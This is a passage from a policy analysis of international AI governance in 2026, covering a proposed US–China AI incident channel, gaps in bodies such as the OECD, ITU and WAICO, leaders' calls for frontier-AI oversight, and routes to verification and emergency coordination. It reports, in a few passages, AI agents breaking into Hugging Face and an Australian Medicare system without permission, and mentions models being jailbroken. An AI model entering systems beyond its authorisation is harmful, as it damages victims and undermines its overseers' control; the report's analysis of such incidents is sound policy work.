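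The meeting produced few public results. China's account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and a plan for steadier relations in general, while the United States had not yet published its own account, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported at the time. In the Global Times version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The most specific outcome was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent reported in a television interview. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

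None of these accounts reports progress on the incident channel. Governments may be making progress privately, since they have good reasons not to publish the details of a crisis line. But developers cannot know what to report to their governments if the definition of a reportable incident is secret.

#### What counts as an incident

The September statements do not define an AI emergency. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, gave three possibilities in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. Each would involve different officials and a different degree of urgency.

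According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of alerts about a serious incident involving a government's own models. Such alerts are a natural place to start, but the sender has to know whose model was involved. Nobody knew whose model was involved in the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. A government that waits until it is certain may send its warning after the other side has drawn its own conclusion, so the channel should also carry questions and provisional reports.

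A broader definition could follow the WHO's four questions, where two yes answers are enough to require a notice. Both attacks in 2026 were unusual, and both risked spreading abroad, since the Medicare agent belonged to a foreign company and developers around the world download models from Hugging Face. Both would therefore have required a notice, even though the harm was limited. The WHO's test catches events early because it does not require serious damage.

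A broad test could also produce too many alerts. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) cites an EU agency that recorded 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322 affected more than one EU country, which is almost one a day in Europe alone. Few of them may have involved AI, but hackers increasingly use it, and people would soon stop paying attention to a channel that carried every such case. Governments could limit the channel to AI agents acting without instructions, attacks on essential services and thefts of advanced models.

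They would also be wise to define incidents by what an AI system did rather than why it did it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue", because OpenAI had given them a hacking task and the access to attempt it. Experts could argue for months about whether the agents were rogue, but it takes much less time to establish that an agent entered someone else's computers without permission.

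#### Who answers

Neither Beijing nor Washington has said publicly who would answer calls on an AI hotline between them, a question Kahn (2026) raised in September in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*. A diplomat who could calm a political dispute might not understand a technical warning, and an engineer who understood the warning could not speak for the president.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff are on duty day and night and exchange written messages. This has advantages over a telephone line between leaders, because staff can translate a message carefully, check it with specialists and send routine notices without causing alarm. Al-Sayed thinks the model could work for AI if the United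 States and China avoid its limitations.

The AI channel lacks a list of events that each side must report. Arms-control treaties gave the nuclear centres much of their work by specifying which missile launches and movements had to be reported. The United States and Russia extended their centres to cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration reportedly used the link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it did not settle the dispute over what Russia had done.

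A channel is also useless if one side will not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Staff who exchange routine messages every week might be less likely to break off contact in a crisis, because replying would be part of their job rather than a political gesture.

#### Why an alert may not be believed

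Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supported a hotline as a step in the right direction but doubted that the two governments agree on when to send a warning or how to respond. They also have little reason to trust each other's word. If a government's agents attacked by accident, it would send the message "this was not deliberate". A government that had ordered the attack and wanted time would send the same message, so the recipient could not tell from the message alone whether the attack was an accident.

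Evidence would make the message more credible. OpenAI's records of its agents' instructions and actions helped establish that the Hugging Face attack came from a test. A Chinese investigator would want to see such records before accepting a similar explanation, but sharing them could expose a developer's methods and the details of security flaws. The same conflict between proof and secrecy makes verification hard. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. That might build habits of contact, but it probably wouldn't settle a serious accusation.

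Sometimes prompt action would be more convincing than any explanation. If an American company's AI agents were inside a Chinese network, the US government could tell Chinese officials when the activity would stop and have the company stop it within the hour. If it stopped at that time, the officials would have some evidence that the Americans were trying to end the attack. This works only if the company has told the US government about the activity, and neither country's promise to the other requires its companies to report it.

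### Two governments or all of them

There is a good case for starting with the United States and China, where most leading developers work. Both are nuclear powers, and a misread attack between them could do more damage than one between almost any other pair of states. Two governments can also agree faster than 193, and they can share details that would be unsafe to circulate widely, since criminals could use an alert about an unpatched security flaw to exploit it.

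But this channel would not have covered the Medicare case. The agent was American and the victim was Australian, so the channel would not have obliged the United States to tell anyone. Agents can reach any country with an internet connection, and the countries with the weakest response teams most need warnings from elsewhere. A channel between two governments can also close during a dispute between them, when it matters most.

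An open system would let any state receive warnings and ask questions. It could also provide an assessor who works for neither the attacker's government nor the victim's. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues favour a UN-centred framework for AI safety for broader reasons, including fragmentation among existing efforts. But wide membership gives more people the chance to leak a warning, and powerful states can still leave, as the United States left the WHO after giving notice in January 2025.

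A lack of reciprocity may be a larger obstacle. Any country can have a disease outbreak, so every government gains from a system in which all of them report. For now, most warnings about advanced AI would come from the United States and China. They would have to disclose the most and would face most of the embarrassment, while other countries would get most of the benefit. The two governments therefore have a reason to prefer a private arrangement. The nuclear convention faced a milder version of this problem. Most countries had no reactors in 1986, but governments that did have them also had neighbours with reactors and wanted to be warned.

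The convention offers a way to combine the two approaches. Its members can notify one another directly or through the IAEA, and may make closer arrangements with particular countries. A notification system for AI incidents could likewise send every affected government a short notice naming the developer, the time of the incident, the kind of system affected and whether the attack has stopped. Technical details could go only to the response teams and governments that need them. The channel between the United States and China could handle the most sensitive cases without being the only way to learn of an incident.

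A short notice would have informed Australia sooner and given companies besides Hugging Face a reason to check their systems, though it would not have prevented either attack in 2026. The benefit would have been modest because those incidents caused limited harm, but it could be large if the next agent reaches a hospital network or a power grid. Setting up contact offices and agreeing on a form would cost little compared with inspecting data centres.

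### Rating

| Test | International bodies | US–China channel | Response teams and FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None to coordinate AI emergencies | Agreement between the two presidents | Cybersecurity, whether or not AI is involved |
| Reach | No common system for AI alerts | The two countries with most leading developers, and nobody else | Teams in many countries, but only six in low-income ones |
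| Product | No AI alerts, joint assessments or exercises | No known alerts or published procedure | Daily exchange about cyberattacks |
| Leverage | No right to demand information from developers or states | No known duty on companies to inform their governments | Voluntary cooperation |

No international body coordinates the response to AI emergencies, so this function is rated "not performed". Cybersecurity response teams handle part of the technical work when an emergency involves hacking, but they have no means of assessing an AI emergency or organizing a response between governments. The rating could rise to "partly performed" for the US and China if the channel between them had permanent staff, an agreed definition of an incident, and regular test messages or exercises. Other countries would still need a way to receive warnings, and every government would still depend on developers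 to notice what their own agents had done.

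## Which states the existing bodies leave out

An incident channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia, and would not warn Kenya or Nepal. Functions that existing bodies perform better have the same weakness. The four tests require participation only from the states with leading developers, so a body could pass all four and still do nothing for most governments.

How much a state loses by being outside a body depends on what the body produces. Anyone can read the UN panel's report or the OECD's incident entries, but a confidential warning helps only the governments that receive it. Joint tests fall in between. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so its annotators could catch the machine judges' errors in Kiswahili. The institutes also tested models in Hindi and Telugu, but India is not a member.

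### Who belongs to what

The last column of the table counts low-income countries as the World Bank defines them, about 25 in all.

| Body | United States | China | EU | India | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI work | Yes | No | Yes | Through the Global Partnership on AI | None |
| G7 process | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
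| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Yes | Yes | Through national standards organizations | Yes | A few |
| ITU | Yes | Yes | Through its member states | Yes | All |
| UN scientific panel | Two experts, but the government voted against the appointments | Two experts | Experts from member states | At least one expert | All belong to the Assembly that appoints the panel |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | No | Ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database | No | None among the negotiators |
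| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | No | Ratified | No | No | At least one, Sudan |

A "yes" means different things in different rows. The members of SC 42 are standards organizations, and the UN panel's experts do not represent their governments. Sources also disagree about whether anyone has ratified the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, wrote in August 2026 that nobody had, but the Dutch Treaty Database dates the EU's ratification to 15 May. The database seems the better evidence because it gives a specific date. A non-European state that did not help negotiate the convention can still join by invitation, but only after the convention enters into force and with the consent of every party.

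### The count of 2024

Seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all seven initiatives that its High-level Advisory Body on AI examined, and 118 were party to none (UN, 2024).

The first figure is less informative than it looks because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The figure of 118 is more informative, although the Advisory Body left out regional agreements and anything inside the UN, including UNESCO's Recommendation, which almost every state has adopted.

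Both figures are now out of date. The network of AI safety institutes, formed two months after the count, added no new states, because each of its members had already joined at least one of the seven initiatives. But in 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gave every UN member a seat in a forum devoted to AI. Interest has also grown. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

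### Two days in Geneva

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Governments, companies, academics and civil society use it to compare policies and discuss cooperation on civilian AI. It cannot adopt rules, and its co-chairs summarize the discussion. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

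Secretary-General António Guterres counted 111 countries as new to such talks, close to the Advisory Body's 118, though the two counts may not cover the same countries. Attendance improved, but it is a modest measure of participation. Even if the chairs had given governments all 16 hours of two working days, each of the 193 could have spoken for only about five minutes.

Magliveras writes that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. A government that has never taken part in talks on AI governance can use the Dialogue mainly to learn what others are doing and to say what it needs.

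### The organization in Shanghai

China offers the same governments a more permanent seat. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The 29 states that signed on 16 July 2026 included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none belonged to the G7 or the EU.

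Eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, so at least one government sees no conflict in signing both.

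The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. Lianhe Zaobao's *上海原市长龚正等12名正部级官员履新职* reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Russia accepted it on 18 November. No third ratification is known. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

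#### What the charter allows

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article, which answers part of Guey and colleagues' earlier question about who pays and who decides. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match members' supply of AI technology with other members' demand,
- build members' capacity to use AI,
- align national strategies, rules and technical standards,
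- encourage joint research and open-source development,
- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work,
- cooperate with other international organizations.

Existing bodies partly perform most of these tasks. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but its functions do not include testing models, inspecting developers or responding to emergencies. WAICO is therefore another body for standards and capacity-building, and it does not fill the gaps in verification and emergency coordination.

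A Council of all members takes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council meets in full session once a year, needs two-thirds of the members present, and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26. If all 26 voted, 18 members, fewer than half the total, could bind the rest. Magliveras puts the figure for the original 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of the minimum attendance of 20 is 14. He also worries that WAICO might have only three members early on, when two of them could hold a valid meeting.

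Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, adjusted for their level of development. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. The Council will decide how strictly to apply that condition, for example if a Chinese AI company both donates to WAICO and supplies its members.

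Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because the functions he lists involve aligning and promoting rules, and none expressly gives WAICO the power to impose them.

#### What members and critics expect

Developing countries have a practical reason to join. Mills cites an estimate by the UN official Amandeep Gill that researchers and developers in Africa's 54 countries have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs in total, or under 19 per country on average. In Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun argues that global governance cannot become fairer until developing countries have more capacity and a stronger voice. He also defends each country's right to develop AI in its own way.

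Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 interprets that last point more critically. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he says that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means deference to state control of information. He expects WAICO to make Chinese approaches to AI seem normal, so that members promote them in more influential forums.

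Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, is more sceptical that WAICO will write influential rules. On the evidence so far, she thinks it mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that Chinese norms are more likely to spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure. She also thinks many countries would benefit if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones.

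Her account fits the charter better than the description of the organization as a rival regulator does. But Caster's concern doesn't depend on formal powers, because an organization that trains officials every year can influence how they write laws without adopting any rules.

### Why Washington objects

The US government rejects global governance of AI on principle. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies, and that a good future depended on free citizens and sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. The American vote against the scientific panel's members and Trump's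 attack on "globalist regulation" are consistent with this position.

The American position has changed. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 states co-sponsored, according to Mills. In July China led one on capacity-building, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both unanimously. Neither was binding, so an American government could support them and still oppose a regulator, but opposing a scientific panel with no powers goes much further than opposing a regulator.

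The present US government objects to forums that are open to everyone and that it does not lead, but it does not reject cooperation in general. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. On 15 November it signed a declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The State Department said at the time that no nation could secure the foundations of the superintelligence era alone.

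The oldest reply is about fairness. The Advisory Body argued in 2024 that a few companies in a few countries develop AI and that most people live with the results without having a say. Magliveras adds that national or regional rules are not enough, and thinks the UN should have acted, although he describes it as "in tatters". At the Security Council, France argued more narrowly that AI is a question of international security because it gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in hacking, biology and chemistry.

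The sovereignty argument also works against the United States. Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on the day Kratsios spoke. Australia had not chosen the safeguards on OpenAI's agent and could not check them. From Australia's point of view, leaving each nation to govern its own developers had failed to protect a sovereign government from another nation's developers.

The US position is stronger where a global body would have real power. Most of the leading developers are American, so they would undergo most of the inspections and disclose most of the secrets, under rules decided by a majority from countries with little to disclose. A US government of either party might refuse those terms. But this reasoning does little to justify refusing to tell Australia that an American AI agent is inside an Australian computer.

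### Wide membership or technical access

The ITU and the UN panel involve nearly every state, but neither can examine a closed model before its release. The British, American and EU members of the much smaller network of AI safety institutes have at least some access to such models. Developers have reason to prefer a small group because each additional government is another possible source of leaks. A universal body would also have to include states that the United States suspects of wanting to steal the models.

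But a small membership does not by itself produce access. The OECD and the G7 also leave out most of the world, yet they rely on what companies choose to report about themselves. Kenya's part in the network's joint exercises suggests that a poorer country could join such a body and still depend on the results that richer members give it.

SC 42 comes closest to avoiding the trade-off. American and Chinese experts draft technical documents there together, probably because standards describe procedures and can be written without revealing a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency goes further by combining wide membership with inspections. Its members accepted inspections by treaty, and many received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. Governments have not yet offered a comparable bargain on AI to developers' home states or anyone else.

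### Who coordinates the bodies

Nobody coordinates all eight bodies in the table. Within the UN, the ITU and UNESCO jointly lead a group of agencies that exchange information about their AI work. The Advisory Body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support and coordinate its recommendations. It also proposed an exchange where standards organizations could work with companies and civil society. The UN's digital technology office does part of the proposed AI office's work by helping to run the scientific panel, but it has no authority over the OECD, ISO or the network of AI safety institutes. WAICO has a duty to cooperate with other organizations, but that duty does not bind them.

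Duplication burdens the smallest governments most. In July 2026 an official from a small country could have attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on the 6th and 7th and the WAICO signing in Shanghai on the 16th, with the ITU's summit in between. The United States can send a different team to each, but a ministry with three people working on AI would lose much of the month to these meetings. Duplication can also leave developers with competing rules, as may happen with the ITU's and SC 42's separate projects on testing generative AI.

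Having several bodies also has advantages. If all the work went through one organization, American opposition could stall it, whereas the OECD and the network can carry on while UN members argue. Smaller states can also bargain. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. As of October, it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to have also joined WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules. Few other governments have so far managed to maintain access to both groups, which suggests that the two are turning into blocs.

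The most serious consequence is that information stays within each group. A test result from the network may not reach a WAICO member that uses the same model, and a fault that Vietnamese officials find in a Chinese model may not reach Britain. Giving more countries seats would only partly solve this, because many governments have little to exchange. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on testing and verification, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

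## Whether the gaps need a new organization

Adding members to the existing bodies would not give any of them the right to inspect a data centre or the job of answering an emergency call. Governments could provide both by widening an existing body's mandate, linking several bodies in a network, creating a small mechanism without a standing organization, or founding a new organization by treaty. Political leaders called three times for stronger oversight of frontier AI between September and November 2026, and each time they left that choice open.

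### Three calls in nine weeks

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

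Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the call itself names no existing body, and enabling verification could mean anything from publishing a test method to sending inspectors into data centres. The call also creates no agency and defines no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

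The proposed trigger for a meeting also suits emergencies poorly, because a model can cross a capability threshold without harming anyone, while one below it can still break into a hospital's computer systems. Australia's prime minister signed the call 11 days after his government learned of the Medicare breach, but the call would not clearly have required a meeting about that breach.

The signatories had not agreed on a plan for the institution. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had separately discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. When journalists asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and public funding for Yoshua Bengio's research.

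The second call came from a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its premise is that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

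ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) details the signatories' commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the network of AI safety institutes, and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers will admit qualified independent experts and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories also promise better early warning and notification of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperating in emergencies.

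Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the declaration at first, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. BetaKit's six governments do not include Japan, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists among the first endorsers. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

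The French group CeSIA objected that the call has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would fail unless regulators followed it up. Both are right about enforcement. The repository could still help, because anyone could see which developers had published nothing, and standard formats would make thin results easier to spot than they are in the company reports the OECD publishes.

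António Guterres issued the third call on 23 November, at a summit the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports. He said it should include common safety measures, coordinated testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Berliner Zeitung adds that governments would report serious incidents across borders.

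Guterres did not say who would carry out the oversight. He told the summit he wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model, and WAM reports that he hoped to achieve this through comparable assessments and common terminology. The UN official Amandeep Gill said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty. "Independent oversight" may therefore mean national regulators using similar methods rather than an international inspectorate.

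| | Norway–Finland call | Paris call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and testing | Common standards and mandatory tests before deployment | Common evaluation framework and public repository | Common safety measures and coordinated testing |
| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious incidents | Early warning and notification | Reports across borders |
| Verification | A possible institution to "enable" it | Access for independent experts, but no inspection of states | Independent evaluation and oversight, by nobody in particular |
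| Emergency coordination | Meetings when models cross thresholds | Shutdown mechanisms, and a study of a cooperation mechanism | No joint response described |
| Existing body named for the work | None | Network of AI safety institutes, for testing | None for oversight |

### Four routes and their precedents

Governments have tried each of the four routes to address other dangers. The costs below are approximate, and most cover the established organization but not the diplomacy that created it.

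| Route | Precedent | Legal step | Who can block it | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen a mandate | Amending the IAEA Statute to enlarge its board | Two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | A little over a third of members, by doing nothing | Approved in 1999 and still not in force 25 years later | Little for the amendment, but over €150 million a year for IAEA inspections |
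| Widen a mandate | ITU resolution on AI | Decision of a conference held every four years | In practice a determined minority, because members seek consensus | Failed in 2018, passed in 2022 | Existing budget |
| Link existing bodies | Joint plan for radiation emergencies | Agreement among the organizations | Each organization, for its own part only | Committee in 1986, first joint plan in 2000 | No separate organization to fund |
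| Small mechanism | UN Secretary-General's investigations of chemical and biological weapons use | General Assembly resolution | The government whose territory the experts need to enter | Resolution in 1987, five months to get into Syria in 2013 | No standing inspectorate |
| New organization | OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate | Treaty with 65 ratifications | Any negotiating state, because the talks ran on consensus | 17 years | About €80 million a year |
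| New organization, started early | Preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban | Resolution of the treaty's signatories | Any of 44 named states can block the treaty, but not the commission | Under three years | About $130 million a year |

#### Widening a mandate

The IAEA amendment would have raised the number of seats on its board from 35 to 43. No member can veto it, but most have never completed the domestic steps to accept it. Three earlier amendments took between about one and five years, so the procedure can work when members care enough. An AI amendment would be far more controversial than extra seats. It would also only authorize the IAEA to do the work. Each government would still have to agree separately to let inspectors in, as governments do for nuclear material.

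Members can sometimes widen an organization's mandate without amending its treaty. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Seven months later, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff identify the attackers. Russia argued that the members had exceeded the treaty, even though chemical weapons were already the OPCW's subject. A vote to let nuclear or chemical inspectors examine computers would be much easier to challenge.

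The ITU's subject is closer to AI, but its 2022 resolution covers AI as it relates to telecommunications and information technology, and gives the ITU no power over developers. The next chance to change this was the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting, which was scheduled for November 2026. The conference is not known to have given the ITU a role in verification or emergencies. If it did not, the next regular opportunity is in 2030. An amendment to the ITU's constitution needs approval from two-thirds of the delegations and binds only the states that ratify it.

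#### Linking existing bodies

After Chernobyl, several international organizations set up a committee to coordinate their response to radiation emergencies. About 20 now take part, including the WHO and the bodies responsible for weather, shipping, aviation and policing. Under their joint plan, the IAEA collects and checks the facts, meteorologists forecast where radioactive material will drift, and the WHO advises on health. None gave up any authority to join, which helps explain why the arrangement has lasted.

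The plan works because a treaty requires governments to notify others of serious accidents, which gives the IAEA information to pass on. A network of AI bodies would have no such source of information, but it could still agree in advance which body would assess a hacking agent and which would assess a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

The UN has already laid some claim to this coordinating role. In September 2025, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres presented the Global Dialogue as a complement to the OECD's and the G7's work and a "stable home" for coordination. He also called the scientific panel the world's early warning system. A panel that reports once a year can warn of slow trends, but not of an attack in progress.

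#### A mechanism without a standing organization

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when any member state reports one. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and a small UN office keeps the list. The experts stay in their ordinary jobs until the Secretary-General needs them. The General Assembly gave him this authority in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it a year later. An investigation does not need the Council's approval, so no permanent member can veto it.

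The investigation in Syria shows how much still depends on the host government. Syria asked for an inquiry in March 2013, then spent months negotiating where the team could go. The experts reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, a much larger attack hit the suburb of Ghouta. Because the team was already in the country, it could visit the area within a week, take samples and interview survivors. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, it reported clear evidence of the nerve agent sarin, but it had no authority to say who was responsible.

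#### A new organization by treaty

Formal talks on the chemical weapons treaty began in a working group in 1980. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the OPCW opened in 1997, after 65 states had ratified the treaty. Any 65 would have sufficed. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with states that hadn't joined, so American chemical companies stood to lose exports and lobbied for ratification. The United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect. If talks on an AI treaty began in 2027 and took as long, the new organization would open in 2044.

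The test-ban negotiators were quicker, starting in January 1994 and finishing in August 1996. India blocked consensus on their text, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. To begin work before then, the signatories created a preparatory commission in November 1996, which has built roughly 300 monitoring facilities and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

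### Which route suits verification

A foreign inspector can enter a data centre only if the host government agrees, whichever organization employs the inspector. Giving the job to the IAEA would avoid the need for a new personnel office and new rules for handling secrets, but governments would still have to negotiate access. It could also harm nuclear inspections, because governments that now accept them might cooperate less if they were in a bitter dispute with the same agency over computing.

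Networks cannot solve the access problem either. Connecting the AI safety institutes, satellite researchers and the IAEA would improve their methods, but it would not give them a right of entry, which none of them has.

A mechanism like the Secretary-General's would be more useful, and the General Assembly could create it over American or Chinese objections. If one government accused another of a secret training run, the accused could try to clear its name by inviting experts from an agreed list to examine the site. The mechanism would be less useful against a government with something to hide, which could refuse. Computing also leaves poorer evidence than sarin. The team in Syria found traces of sarin in soil and blood, but the owner of a data centre can delete or alter its logs unless someone has installed tamper-resistant records beforehand.

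Routine inspections would need a treaty, but not necessarily an organization to run them. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors to check the elimination of their intermediate-range missiles. The United States and China could do the same for large training runs, with only two governments to satisfy. Other countries would then have to trust the results they reported, and the arrangement would miss a large project elsewhere. An international body becomes more valuable as more countries build big clusters, or if third parties want evidence from neither power.

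Like the test-ban commission, a small AI commission set up by signatories could start work before such a treaty is in force. It could collect voluntary declarations of large clusters, compare them with satellite images and power data, and try out chip counts in countries that volunteer. But it would know much less about compliance than the test-ban commission does, because instruments can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a data centre's heat and electricity use are weak evidence of what its chips are computing. More of its work would therefore have to wait for access to data centres.

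The conditions for the treaty to take effect would matter as much as its inspection rules. Requiring every state on a list to ratify first ensures that none of them is bound while a rival on the list stays free, but it lets any one of them hold up the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead required a set number of ratifications, which avoids this problem but risks starting without the countries that matter most. A limit on frontier training would achieve little without the United States and China, so the limit would probably have to depend on both joining. Declarations and trial inspections could start with whichever states are ready.

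Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, take a more optimistic view than most of the technical literature, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This claim already looks right for counting declared chips, but it is still a forecast for checking what those chips compute.

### Which route suits emergencies

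An emergency desk needs far less from governments than an inspectorate does. It needs someone on duty who can receive a notice, work out which countries the incident might affect, and call the right person in each. No one has to admit foreign inspectors, and most of the information in a first warning, such as the time of the attack and the signs to look for, is not very commercially sensitive.

The desk would also be cheap. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes between four and five people, or about six with holidays and illness. Two posts, one for an engineer and one for a diplomat, would need about 12 people. At an assumed $200,000 per person, salaries would come to $2.4 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of any of the inspectorates. Secure communications, translation and exercises would add to this, but probably not enough to make the desk's cost comparable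 to an inspectorate's.

A network linking the cybersecurity response teams, the AI safety institutes and the WHO would supply most of the technical help, but no one in it would be responsible for starting the response. A government facing an emergency should not have to choose among several organizations, each of which may think another is handling it. The radiation plan avoids this problem by having the IAEA coordinate the response.

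Finding an equivalent for AI is a political problem more than a legal one. The ITU has the necessary members, but Western governments have long resisted giving it a larger role in security. When it revised its telecommunications regulations in 2012, 89 states signed at the time and 55 did not. The United States and Britain objected partly to language on security and the internet. The OECD has the best form for describing incidents, but China is not a member. The UN Secretariat is open to every country, but American opposition would be strongest there.

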